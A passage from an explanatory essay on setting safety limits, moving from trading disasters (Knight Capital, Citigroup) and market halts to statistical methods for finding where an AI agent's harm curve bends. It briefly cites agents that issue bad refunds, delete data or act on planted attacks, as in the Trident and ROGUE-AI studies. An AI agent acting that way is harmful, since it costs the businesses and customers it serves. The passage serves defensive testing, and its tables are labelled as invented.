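The law fails for small orders, where the price move is proportional to size. The cost then grows with the square of the order, which still gives no threshold. For large orders, *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) predicts major deviations once trading has moved the price of a typical share by 0.5% to 2%. For the share in the table, that means orders of between 6% and 100% of daily volume. Sato and Kanazawa also left out days when the exchange's price limits or circuit breakers took effect, so their evidence doesn't cover the days when a firm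 would most want to know its losses.

A good theory might predict what happens outside the measured range, but *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) reports no consensus on why the law holds. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* rejects one recent explanation for assuming that an order's average effect on the price is about as large as the price's random fluctuations.

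### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, its software traded by mistake, and no working cap limited the total it could trade. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

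Knight's order router filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg, unused since 2003, was still on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody retested the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old switch, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers.

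When the market opened on August 1, customers' orders switched on Power Peg on that server. Power Peg no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending new orders. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million on them.

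Staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so orders activated Power Peg there too. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent employees 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but no software stopped the orders when the account went over it. The main monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, didn't display the limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when volume was high. A 9.5% price band didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 orders had. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those coming in.

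On average, Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced $2 million limit would have stopped the router almost immediately. Knight ultimately lost about 7% of the value of those positions. The same percentage loss on a $2 million position would have been about $140,000.

One failure isn't enough to draw a harm curve, although the SEC's figures for individual stocks look a little like one. In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading and the price moved by more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of trading and the price moved by more than 10%. But the SEC selected these stocks by price move as well as by volume, so the figures leave out any stock that Knight traded heavily without moving the price much.

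The damage to Knight as a company may have had a threshold. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly used test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and carried on. The loss in August 2012 left it with serious capital problems, and its parent company merged with another trading firm within a year.

### The $444 billion basket

No limit stopped the orders at Knight, but some limits did work at Citigroup's London trading arm on May 2, 2022, while others failed. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. A missing data feed hid the mistake by making the system use an index price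 of −1, so the one field the trader checked showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Sale the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Left after the order system's hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading system | $189 billion |
| Left after the trading system suspended some orders | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

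A hard block is a limit that traders can't override, unlike a soft block, which is a warning they can dismiss. The two hard blocks that applied limited each stock to $2 billion and 200 million shares, and they removed 58 stocks worth $248 billion.

The soft blocks did not stop any of the order. The order set off 711 messages in a single window, which showed 18 lines at a time. According to the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks at once without scrolling down, then clicked "OK" on a second window that gave the total as about $196 billion.

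The trading system was set to spread the sale over the whole day, and its checks suspended 242 orders. Monitoring staff didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the sale after about 14 minutes, when Citigroup had sold less than 1% of what the system had accepted. The bank still lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

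A $2 billion limit on each of 349 stocks allows almost $700 billion in total. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the value of the whole basket since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident. Eleven days after the incident, London added a block at $4 billion, which is 69 times the sale the trader intended and nearly three times what Citigroup sold that morning. A limit that high blocks absurdly large orders, but it doesn't mark a point where losses begin to rise.

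Citigroup had also loosened a control that suspended an order once the stock's price had moved too far. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, it raised the trigger from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new level for two years. The FCA found that a 5% trigger would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

A limit on single orders can even contribute to an error. The PRA reports that in May 2018 Citigroup meant to buy and sell 3.5 million shares of one company at the closing price, so that the trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff then split the purchase and sent an order for 2 million shares, with no price limit, to the closing auction. They didn't notice that the sale had been rejected until the auction was over. The purchase drove up the closing price, and when the price fell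 back the next morning, Citigroup lost $2.7 million, more than a tenth of the order's value.

Under the square-root law, an order that size would move the price of a share with 2% volatility by less than 2%. But the law describes orders that traders execute in small pieces, not one placed in an auction with no price limit.

### What the rules require

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, almost two years before Knight's failure. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, added up for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also block orders that appear to be duplicates or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight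 had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule.

EU rules require price bands, a maximum value and volume for each order, a limit on the number of messages to the exchange, and a limit on how often a trading strategy can repeat automatically. The UK's *Resilience of Trading Systems* contains the same price, value, volume and message limits.

ESMA's non-binding briefing addresses the kind of loop that caused Knight's losses. It says that firms can't rely only on checking each small order, and that their software must also add up the small orders and compare the total with the original order. ESMA doesn't count a limit as a hard block if the trader can override it or avoid it by splitting the order into smaller ones.

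These rules specify which limits firms must have, but not how high to set them. The SEC's rule requires "appropriate" thresholds and leaves the amounts to the broker.

### Where firms get their numbers

European share prices crashed briefly on the morning of Citigroup's error, and ESMA (2024) later launched a review of pre-trade checks with national regulators. Manninen, Pesonen and Åkerfeldt (2024) report the answers from Finland in *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers*. One firm derived its maximum order sizes from limits its clients had set. Some limits were based on how much risk each business unit was allowed to take. Another firm relied on experience and set its maximum order value as low as it could without hampering daily trading.

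One Finnish firm had not tested its controls or checked their settings since introducing them, although it tested its alerts whenever an algorithm changed. The number of firms was small, and most gave little reason for their choices.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers ten firms that trade with their own money. Most adjusted their limits to the type of algorithm and asset. Some also tested algorithms against data from past market crises. Firms sent small pilot trades to the live market and studied the results before expanding.

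ESMA expects firms to base their limits on quantitative data and to consider volatility, how easily they can trade each asset and how much risk they will accept. It also expects them to count how often each limit is triggered. ESMA considers it good practice for firms to measure how their orders move prices during the day and to adjust the limits accordingly, "when feasible". This is the only method in these reviews that resembles a measured harm curve. Otherwise, firms base their limits mainly on capital, clients' instructions, past trading and judgement.

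Firms could use the square-root law instead. Sato and Kanazawa point out that large investors already use it to estimate their trading costs. Citigroup's limits show how much the two approaches can differ. After the 2022 error, it added a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume. If the law held for orders that large, an order at the limit would cost more than 900 times as much as an order for 1% of the volume.

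But the law's curve has no threshold, so it can't supply a limit without a tolerance. Capital and clients' instructions are reasonable bases for that tolerance, since they reflect how much the firm or its clients can afford to lose. The Finnish firm that set its limit just above its normal needs didn't need a harm curve. Its method keeps unnecessary exposure low but doesn't show whether the remaining exposure is safe.

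### Do halts pull prices towards them?

Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone at once. Under the US rules in force in March 2020, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index fell 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reached 13%. A 20% fall closed the market for the rest of the day.

Critics of such halts argue that they can cause the falls they are meant to contain. A trader who fears being unable to sell during a halt has a reason to sell before it, which pushes prices towards the halt level. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam published a model of this "magnet effect" in 1994, and events in China in January 2016 seemed to confirm it. New Chinese rules halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On January 7, prices fell 5% within the first 15 minutes, then reached the 7% limit within minutes of reopening.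 Regulators suspended the system after four trading days.

Defenders reply that halts happen on days when prices are already falling fast, so a rapid fall toward the halt level doesn't show that the level caused the fall. The S&P 500 triggered the 7% halt on four days in March 2020 but did not fall 13% on any of them, even on March 16, when it closed down 12%. A working group of US exchanges and market firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

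Neither case settles the question, because nobody can rerun those days without the halts, the way ROGUE-AI reran its incidents without the hazard. The different outcomes may also reflect how far apart the levels were. After the first halt, the Chinese market was only two percentage points from closing for the rest of the day, while the American market was six points from another 15-minute pause. If the magnet effect is real, a limit can make reaching it more likely. An attacker who knows that an agent will stop at a certain total has a similar reason to hurry.

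### Why agents are harder to measure

Trading firms measure their losses in money, but a firm's own losses don't include the effects on other investors. The SEC notes that Knight's orders gave some of them worse prices and others better ones. An AI agent might leak a customer's address, delete a folder and insult a supplier in the same hour. Whether its harm curve is convex could depend on how the operator converts these harms into dollars.

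Knight and Citigroup could also trade out of their mistakes because other investors would take the other side at some price, but nobody can buy back a leaked address. There is also no reason to expect the power of 1.5 to apply to refunds or deleted files. The cost of a large order rises because other traders' prices move against it, whereas one bad $40 refund doesn't make the next one more expensive.

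A trading firm can usually calculate its exposure by multiplying its positions by current prices, although Knight's staff couldn't quickly tell where the firm's positions were coming from. Agent operators often have no comparable figure for their exposure, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

The largest difference between trading and agents is in the data. Sato and Kanazawa used only stocks with more than 100,000 large orders, nearly all of them presumably placed on purpose. Those orders still help estimate the cost of a mistake, because other traders can't easily tell whether an order of a given size is intentional. But an operator can learn almost nothing from ten thousand correct refunds about how much a runaway agent would pay out, and has to make the agent fail deliberately to measure it.

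## How can a threshold be located by experiment?

To measure an agent's failures safely, an operator has to cause them in a copy of the system where no real money moves. The operator runs the agent there at several settings of one limit, measures the loss at each, and looks for where the losses start to climb.

### Six refund limits

Suppose the refund shop now sells orders of up to $300 and wants to know how far it can raise its limit on a single refund. It tests six limits, from $50 to $300 in steps of $50, and keeps every other limit fixed. A shop that doesn't know the right scale could start with $50, $100, $200, $400 and $800, then test equal steps within the range that seems to contain the threshold. The test has five stages.

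1. **Build a copy that resets.** The copy has its own order database, a fake payment service and simulated customers. A script restores the starting state after each run, so no run inherits damage from the one before.
2. **Plant ordinary hazards.** For example, the delivery feed is a day out of date, so some parcels that have arrived look lost. The shop also builds a matched control, with the same customers and a current feed. In ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues add no rule, pressure or hint that the original incident report lacked, because any of these could change the agent's decision. The shop's hazards should meet the same standard.
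3. **Run every level many times.** Each level gets the same set of scenarios, so no level has easier customers than another.
4. **Read the loss from the payment records.** The copy has to simulate staff checks and the end of the one-day hold, because a refund that staff cancel in time costs nothing. The agent's own account of the day doesn't count.
5. **Plot the mean loss per run and the tail loss.** The mean loss per run is the expected harm.

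Such tests can be cheap. ROGUE-AI's replications cost $3.28 each to build, and rerunning them on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47.

In the invented results below, each run is one working day, and the shop did 400 runs at each level. The standard error measures how far a mean typically is from its true value by chance.

| Refund limit | Mean loss per day | Standard error | Tail loss (worst 1%) |
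|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $6.10 | $0.70 | $60 |
| $100 | $6.80 | $0.80 | $85 |
| $150 | $8.30 | $1.00 | $120 |
| $200 | $19.50 | $2.00 | $310 |
| $250 | $32.40 | $2.60 | $430 |
| $300 | $43.60 | $3.10 | $520 |

In the controls, the mean loss stays near $1 at every limit, so the faulty feed causes the climb. The simulated losses are higher than real losses would be, because the feed fails on every simulated day. If it fails one day in fifty in practice, the shop divides the feed's share of the loss by fifty. This lowers the mean-loss curve without changing where it bends, as long as the refund limit doesn't affect how often the feed fails.

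### A test of curvature

The simplest check for a bend needs three levels. If H(x) is the mean loss at limit x, and d is the gap between levels, the curvature at x is

H(x + d) + H(x − d) − 2H(x).

The second difference is the cost of the next increase minus the cost of the last one. It is zero on a straight line, positive on a convex curve and negative on a concave one. For the shop at $150, it is $19.50 + $6.80 − 2 × $8.30 = $9.70.

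Sampling error could produce a positive number even on a straight line. The middle mean counts twice in the formula, so its squared error counts four times:

standard error = √(2.00² + 0.80² + 4 × 1.00²) = $2.94.

The 95% confidence interval for the curvature therefore runs from about $3.90 to $15.50, which excludes zero. With 100 days per level instead of 400, the standard error would double and the interval would run from −$1.80 to $21.20, so the shop couldn't tell whether the curve bends. This calculation treats the levels as independent. Because the levels share scenarios, the shop could instead calculate the curvature for each scenario and average the results, which usually gives a smaller standard error.

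At the other three levels where the formula applies, the curvature is $0.80, $1.70 and −$1.70, each within one standard error of zero. Testing four levels raises the probability of finding at least one false bend by chance, so the shop should require stronger evidence at each level. The result at $150 is more than three standard errors from zero and would meet that stricter standard.

Economists have applied the same idea to bank stress tests, which estimate how much capital a bank would have left after an imagined recession. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012) use half of the quantity above. They tested 12 large US banks against five years of almost no growth, then made the recession slightly milder and slightly harsher. Bank 1 ended with a capital ratio of 1.639% in the main scenario,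 2.835% in the milder one and 0.373% in the harsher one. The average of the milder and harsher results is 1.604%, which is 0.035 percentage points below the main result. More capital is better for a bank, so a negative difference is the bad sign here.

Banks can rank very differently by the size of their loss and by its curvature. Bank 4 lost only 2.8 points of capital in the main scenario, the fourth-smallest fall, but had the fourth-worst curvature. Bank 6 had the second-largest fall but one of the mildest curvatures. A shop that tested its agent at a single limit would learn only the size of the loss.

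Comparing curvature at different values of d can also help locate a threshold. On a quadratic curve, doubling d multiplies the curvature by four. When Taleb and colleagues doubled the shock to income, Bank 1's curvature grew about fourfold, but Bank 2's grew more than sevenfold, which suggests a sharper bend further out.

They compare the method to measuring a child with an inaccurate tape, which gives the wrong height but still shows that the child is growing. A test that misses a third of every loss would still show where the harm curve bends. An error that changes with the limit is more dangerous because it could hide a threshold. This could happen if the simulated staff catch large refunds more reliably than the real staff do.

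### Fitting a break, and breaks that aren't there

To estimate where the bend lies, the shop can fit two straight lines that meet at a break point k:

H(x) = a + bx + c × max(0, x − k).

Below k, the loss rises by b for each extra dollar of limit, and above k it rises by b + c. A program tries many values of k, finds the best a, b and c for each, and keeps the k that leaves the smallest errors, giving more weight to the more precise means. For the shop's data, the best k is about $147. The loss rises by 1.4 cents per dollar of limit below that point and by about 24 cents above it. Values of k from roughly $130 to $175 are also compatible with the data, so the shop should test more limits in that range before relying on the $147 estimate.

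The program will fit a break to any data, including data from a curve that has none. Suppose the true loss is the square of the limit divided by 1,000, the shop's smooth convex curve from earlier. The losses at the six levels are then $2.50, $10, $22.50, $40, $62.50 and $90. The best broken line has its break at $175 and comes within $1.67 of every point. It removes 96% of the squared error left by a single straight line, which looks like convincing evidence of a threshold even though the true curve has none.

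Changing the tested range can expose a false break, because a real threshold would stay where it was. If the shop tested the same smooth curve from $100 to $600 in steps of $100, the fitted break would move to $350, since on this curve it always falls in the middle of the range.

Another way is to compare the curvature at every level, in dollars:

| True shape | At $100 | At $150 | At $200 | At $250 |
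|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth convex curve | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slope steepens at $150, from 2 to 24 cents | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss jumps from $5 to $160 between $150 and $200 | 0 | 155 | −155 | 0 |

The shop's results (0.8, 9.7, 1.7 and −1.7) look most like the third row. However, a smooth quadratic curve also fits the six means closely enough that sampling error could explain the remaining differences. If 1,600 days per level gave the same means, the smooth curve would no longer fit. The shop has good evidence that its curve bends, but weaker evidence that it bends at a single point.

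Finding a cause for the climb would help more than extra statistics. Suppose the payment records show that refunds above $150 go out by instant bank transfer, which skips the one-day hold. The shop can apply the hold to bank transfers in the copy and repeat the test. If the climb disappears, the shop has confirmed the threshold and can raise the limit once it fixes the hold in the real system.

### What toxicologists learned about safe doses

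Toxicologists have a similar problem when they look for a safe dose of a chemical. For decades they gave groups of animals different doses and used the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest tested dose without evidence of harm. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), explains that studies with few animals or insensitive measurements tend to give a higher "safe" dose because they are less likely to detect harm. If no dose shows a significant effect, the highest one tested becomes the no-effect level.

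The shop would have the same problem if it looked for the highest limit at which the mean loss is not detectably above the loss at $50. The table assumes that the means and the day-to-day variation stay as they were.

| Days per level | Highest limit with no detectable rise |
|---|---|
| 25 | $200 |
| 400 | $150 |
| 1,600 | $100 |

The smallest test approves a limit at which the agent loses more than three times as much as at $50.

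Differences between no-effect levels can also mean very little. *Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies in the regulatory process* (Coja, Adriaanse and colleagues, 2026), also for EFSA, reviewed 461 pesticide ingredients. For 107 of them, dogs had a lower no-effect level than other species in the data used to set an acceptable daily intake. In 83 of these, the levels differed by a factor of three or less, which Coja and colleagues attributed to experimental variability. The spacing of the doses could explain another seven. If carefully run animal studies can differ threefold by chance, two operators who find no-effect limits of $100 and $300 may have agents that don't differ.

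The alternative is the benchmark dose. The toxicologist first chooses a small but biologically important change in response, fits a curve to the results at all doses, and reads off the dose that produces that change. To set a limit, the regulator starts from the lower end of the uncertainty range around that dose. Testing fewer animals widens the range and lowers the starting point, so a weak study no longer produces a higher limit. EFSA has preferred this method since 2009, although no-effect levels remain in use, as the dog review shows.

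Suppose the shop decides that a rise of $3 a day over the loss at $50 would matter. The broken line reaches that rise at a limit of $154 and the smooth quadratic at $145. These limits are close, even though only the broken line has a threshold. Their lower bounds, at 95% confidence, are about $125 for the broken line and $129 for the quadratic. With only 100 days per level, the quadratic's lower bound would fall to about $112. EFSA's guidance is to average many curves, so the answer doesn't depend on choosing the right one.

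More and colleagues think the method is general enough to use in other fields, as long as the response always moves in one direction as the dose rises. A refund limit may break that condition. If a low limit leads the agent to split refunds and lose track of them, raising the limit could reduce the loss at first. The shop would also need a separate curve for the tail loss.

### Two harmless changes that do harm together

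Testing one limit at a time can miss a threshold. Suppose the agent works eight hours a day, and staff review refunds in order, at 40 an hour, until they finish. They cancel every bad refund they reach before its hold ends. One refund in a hundred is bad and costs $40. The shop wants to raise the action rate from 20 refunds an hour to 60 and shorten the hold from 24 hours to one.

| Expected loss per day | 24-hour hold | 1-hour hold |
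|---|---|---|
| 20 refunds an hour | $0 | $0 |
| 60 refunds an hour | $0 | $144 |

At 20 refunds an hour there is no backlog, so a one-hour hold is long enough. At 60 an hour, a refund made t hours into the day waits t/2 hours for review. The longest wait is four hours, which is well within a 24-hour hold. With both changes, 60 refunds an hour and a one-hour hold, every refund made after the second hour goes out before anyone checks it. That is 360 refunds, of which 3.6 are bad on average.

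The harm curve for action rate is flat from 20 to 60 refunds an hour if the shop tests it with the long hold, and the curve for the hold is flat if the shop tests it at the low rate. The threshold for the action rate rises with the hold, from 45 refunds an hour with a one-hour hold to 60 with a four-hour hold and 160 with a 24-hour hold.

The bank stress tests show a similar effect. Faster credit growth, higher credit losses and lower income, applied separately to Bank 2, reduced its capital by 3.6, 5.2 and 10.7 points, a sum of 19.5. Applied together, they reduced it by 33.7 points.

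Testing four limits at six levels each would take 1,296 combinations, or more than half a million runs at 400 runs each. Testing only the current and proposed settings of each limit takes 16 combinations and 6,400 runs. If loosening a limit never reduces harm, the combination with all four proposed settings is the worst of the 16. The shop can test that combination first, and if its loss is acceptable, the other 15 are acceptable too.

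### Limits that researchers have set from data

Agent researchers have begun to choose limits from recorded runs, although they mostly measure how often something goes wrong, not how much harm it does. *Trident* (2026) limits how much an agent's plan can depend on text from strangers. The model that plans the agent's actions never reads such text. A second model reads it and answers fixed questions, and each answer uses up part of a budget measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and a choice among three suppliers uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A second budget covers feedback, such as whether an action succeeded.

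The researchers ran 45 tasks with planted attacks and no effective cap, then used the recordings to work out which runs would have exceeded a given cap. With GPT-4.1 and every approval request granted, attacks succeeded in 4.1% of runs and the agent completed 54.2% of its tasks. Capping both budgets at 32 bits would have lowered these figures to 3.1% and 49.0%. With the other three models, the same cap would have reduced task completion by 8 to 15 percentage points. The capped results are estimates, because a planner given a smaller budget might plan differently.

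*Trident* also suggests a rule based only on runs without attacks: set each budget at the 95th percentile of what the successful runs used. This gave 39 to 88 bits for strangers' text and 10 to 23 bits for feedback, depending on the model, and lowered task completion under attack by 1 to 5 points. Like the Finnish trading firm's order limit, these budgets are based on normal use, not on a point where harm starts to rise. Even a single bit is enough to choose a harmful action if the agent's permissions allow one.

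*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) studies agents that propose changes to mobile networks, such as putting a transmitter to sleep at night. A separate program commits each change, rejects it, or holds it until more evidence arrives. By default, the program can commit an energy-saving change at once if its risk score is 0.30 or less and it passes other checks, and rejects it if the score is 0.80 or more. Liu and colleagues set these thresholds by hand.

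They chose other settings from data. They tried 68 settings of seven competing designs in a simulated network and kept the 42 that passed a statistical test for being unsafe in at most 5% of decision periods. For each design and task, they picked the qualifying setting that performed best, then ran it once on fresh simulations. All 11 chosen settings passed again. The second test matters because the best of many settings may have scored well partly by luck. The shop should likewise confirm its threshold with scenarios that weren't used to find it.

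Liu and colleagues also varied the default thresholds widely, including the commit threshold, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times its usual value. Across 100 threshold combinations for each of two tasks, the upper confidence bound on the rate of unsafe changes never exceeded 1.43%. That resembles a flat region, but each immediate change also had to pass a second risk check, which may have kept the rate low. As in ROGUE-AI, the outcome was only a yes-or-no label.

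### A threshold with a guaranteed average

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that uses past runs to set a threshold with a proven bound on average risk. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies it to agents that look up documents and use tools. A checker gives each step a risk score, and a formula combines these into one score for the run. If the score is at or below a threshold λ, the system accepts the result. Otherwise it intervenes, for instance by asking a person.

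To set λ, the operator collects n past runs and has each one judged as a success or a failure. The rule picks the largest λ for which

(failed runs that would have gone through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the risk the operator accepts. With 199 runs and α = 8%, λ can let through at most 15 failures, because 16/200 is 8%. The extra 1 covers the worst case, in which the next run also fails and goes through. If the next run comes from the same source as the other 199, it is no more likely than any of them to be one of the failures, so its average risk is at most 8%.

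The bound applies to all runs, including those the system stops. In a test where tasks became harder after calibration, Opoku and Banahene report a risk of 5.5% against a target of 8%, but the system intervened in 86.4% of tasks. By their definition of risk, 5.5% of all tasks were failures that went through. Only 13.6% of tasks went through, so about 40% of those were failures. The agents in their tests were simulated or scripted and made no calls to a language model.

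The strict guarantee no longer holds when tasks change, so the method gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones and warns the operator when few do. It also has an alarm that tracks an imaginary gambler's stake, starting at $1. Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 8%. One version multiplies the stake by 3.23 after a failure and by 0.81 after a success. At a failure rate of exactly 8% the stake stays level on average, and at a lower rate it shrinks. In both cases, a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that the stake ever reaches $20 to one in twenty, however long the agent runs. Three failures in the first five checks would take the stake past $20 and set off the alarm. The theorem limits false alarms but not the time it takes to detect a real problem, and the alarm needs something to judge each step as it happens.

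The proof works for any loss with a known maximum, not only for yes-or-no outcomes, so the shop could use it to set the refund limit in dollars. Suppose a daily cap keeps the loss below $2,000. The shop adds up the losses from its 400 test days at a given refund limit, adds $2,000 for the worst possible next day, and divides by 401. The result is $13.27 at a limit of $150 and $24.44 at $200. If the shop tolerates an average loss of $15 a day, it can choose $150.

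This use of the method requires that raising the limit never lowers the loss in any scenario. The guarantee applies only to days like the test days, when the delivery feed was out of date. It bounds only the average loss, so it doesn't cover the shop's tail loss at $150, which is estimated from the worst four of its 400 days.

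## How much testing shows that a region is flat?

The refund shop's test produced failures at every limit, so the shop had losses to average. A more reliable agent might not fail at all during the test, and its measured harm curve would then be perfectly flat. But a short test of a dangerous agent could easily give the same result.

### The rule of three

If an agent fails in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all go well is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves open:

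(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

A failure rate above 3/n would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of tests with n trials. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure, and states it for more than 30 patients.

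An agent that completes 3,000 runs without a failure may still fail once in every 1,000 runs. If a failure could cost $1 million, the expected harm could still be $1,000 per run. If the largest possible loss is M and the operator tolerates an expected harm of t per run, the operator needs 3M/t runs without a failure.

| Largest possible loss | Expected harm not excluded after 3,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed to bring it down to $10 |
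|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1 | 300 |
| $10,000 | $10 | 3,000 |
| $100,000 | $100 | 30,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 300,000 |

Harm can't be negative, so an upper bound on harm at the top of a region also bounds how much harm rises across it. If raising the limit never reduces harm, runs without failures at the highest limit also bound the harm at every lower limit. If a shop does all 3,000 runs at the highest limit and sees no failures, it can bound the failure rate there at 0.1%. If it spreads them evenly over six limits, the bound at the highest limit is only 0.6%. The shop still has to test the lower limits to find where a rise begins.

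The test is still useful after one failure, which raises the bound only from 3/n to about 4.7/n. But comparing two low failure rates takes a lot of runs. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% requires roughly 2,300 runs at each limit, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% requires about ten times as many.

Most agent tests are far smaller. When a ROGUE-AI replication causes no harm, Wang and colleagues put the upper bound on its harm rate at about 20% after 15 sessions and 11% after 30. The rule of three gives 20% and 10%. The results differ slightly because Wang and colleagues use the Wilson formula, which for zero failures is 3.84/(n + 3.84). The 3.84 is 1.96 squared and comes from a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the rule of three leaves 5% on one side. Compared with the rule of three's 3/n, the larger numerator raises the bound and the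 larger denominator lowers it. These effects nearly cancel at 15 sessions, but at 3,000 the Wilson bound is 0.13% and the rule of three gives 0.10%.

### When a bound is too pessimistic

The rule gives a worst case, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such figures makes the estimate even more pessimistic. Suppose a shop checks 3,000 runs for five kinds of failure and finds none. The bound on all five together is 0.1%, because no run had a failure of any of these kinds, but adding five separate bounds of 0.1% would give 0.5%.

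Comparing a bound with an average can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose staff make a costly error in one refund out of 2,000, and an agent has handled 1,000 refunds without one. The bound on the agent's error rate is 0.3%, six times the staff's rate, but the agent may well be safer.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian estimate instead. The operator starts with a prior, a judgement of how likely each failure rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. The estimate depends on the prior, even after 3,000 clean runs. A uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, then gives an average rate of 1 in 3,002, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when little is known, gives about half that. With $1 million at stake, the expected harm is about $333 under the uniform prior and $167 under the Jeffreys prior.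 The paper therefore recommends priors that contain real information. For an agent, that could be the record of similar agents.

A Bayesian estimate is suitable for choosing between two ways of handling refunds. For a permission that could close the shop, the bound is more useful, because a wrong optimistic prior would do far more harm than a wrong pessimistic one.

### Losses too rare to appear in the test

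Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 cost $100 each and the other one costs $1 million. The true average is about $1,100. An operator who observes 100 failures has a 90% chance of seeing only $100 losses and underestimating the average by a factor of eleven. Otherwise, the observed average is at least $10,000, which is far too high. The errors would balance out over many repetitions of the test, but an operator normally runs it once, and the result is usually too low.

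Testing with too few runs can make a harm curve look flat when it isn't. If one run in 1,000 loses everything the limit allows, a test of 400 runs has a 67% chance of missing that failure. The loss from such a failure grows with the limit, so a test that misses it understates harm most at the highest limits.

For losses spread over many sizes, a common model of the tail is

P(L > x) = (x/u)^(−α) for x above u.

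Here P counts only failures that cost more than a cut-off u, and α is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. Losses above u average u × α/(α − 1), so with a cut-off of $1,000 the average is $2,000 when α is 2 and $11,000 when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

To estimate the tail's exponent, the operator discards the losses below u, takes the natural logarithm of x/u for each of the k losses that remain, and divides k by the sum of these logarithms. Suppose 50 losses above $1,000 give an exponent of 1.5. About one in 1,000 losses above $1,000 would then exceed $100,000, but the 50 observed losses would probably not include one that large. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from about 1.08 to 1.92, so the average loss above $1,000 could be anywhere from about $2,100 to $12,900. The fit also assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond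 the largest loss observed.

Measured exponents are often low. Moscadelli (2004), in *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, fitted the tails of losses that 89 banks reported from errors, fraud and similar failures, and estimated an exponent below 1 in six of eight lines of business. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost in a data breach. If cost grows as the number of records to the power 0.76, as in Jacobs's formula, the exponent for cost in dollars is 0.7/0.76, or about 0.92.

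Nobody has comparable data for agents. Khan's catalogue of budget overruns contains eight dollar amounts. Four of them exceed a cut-off of $13.55, which gives an exponent of 0.34. Raising the cut-off to $83 leaves three and gives an exponent of 0.67. The estimate is of little use because dropping one observation roughly doubles it.

A company can't lose more than it has, so its losses have a maximum. With an exponent below 1, the true average loss depends mainly on that maximum. If a hard cap lowers the largest possible loss from $1 million to $10,000, the bound on expected harm falls by a factor of 100. An operator with 3,000 clean runs would need another 297,000 to get the same improvement from testing.

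### Fifteen scenarios, 200 times each

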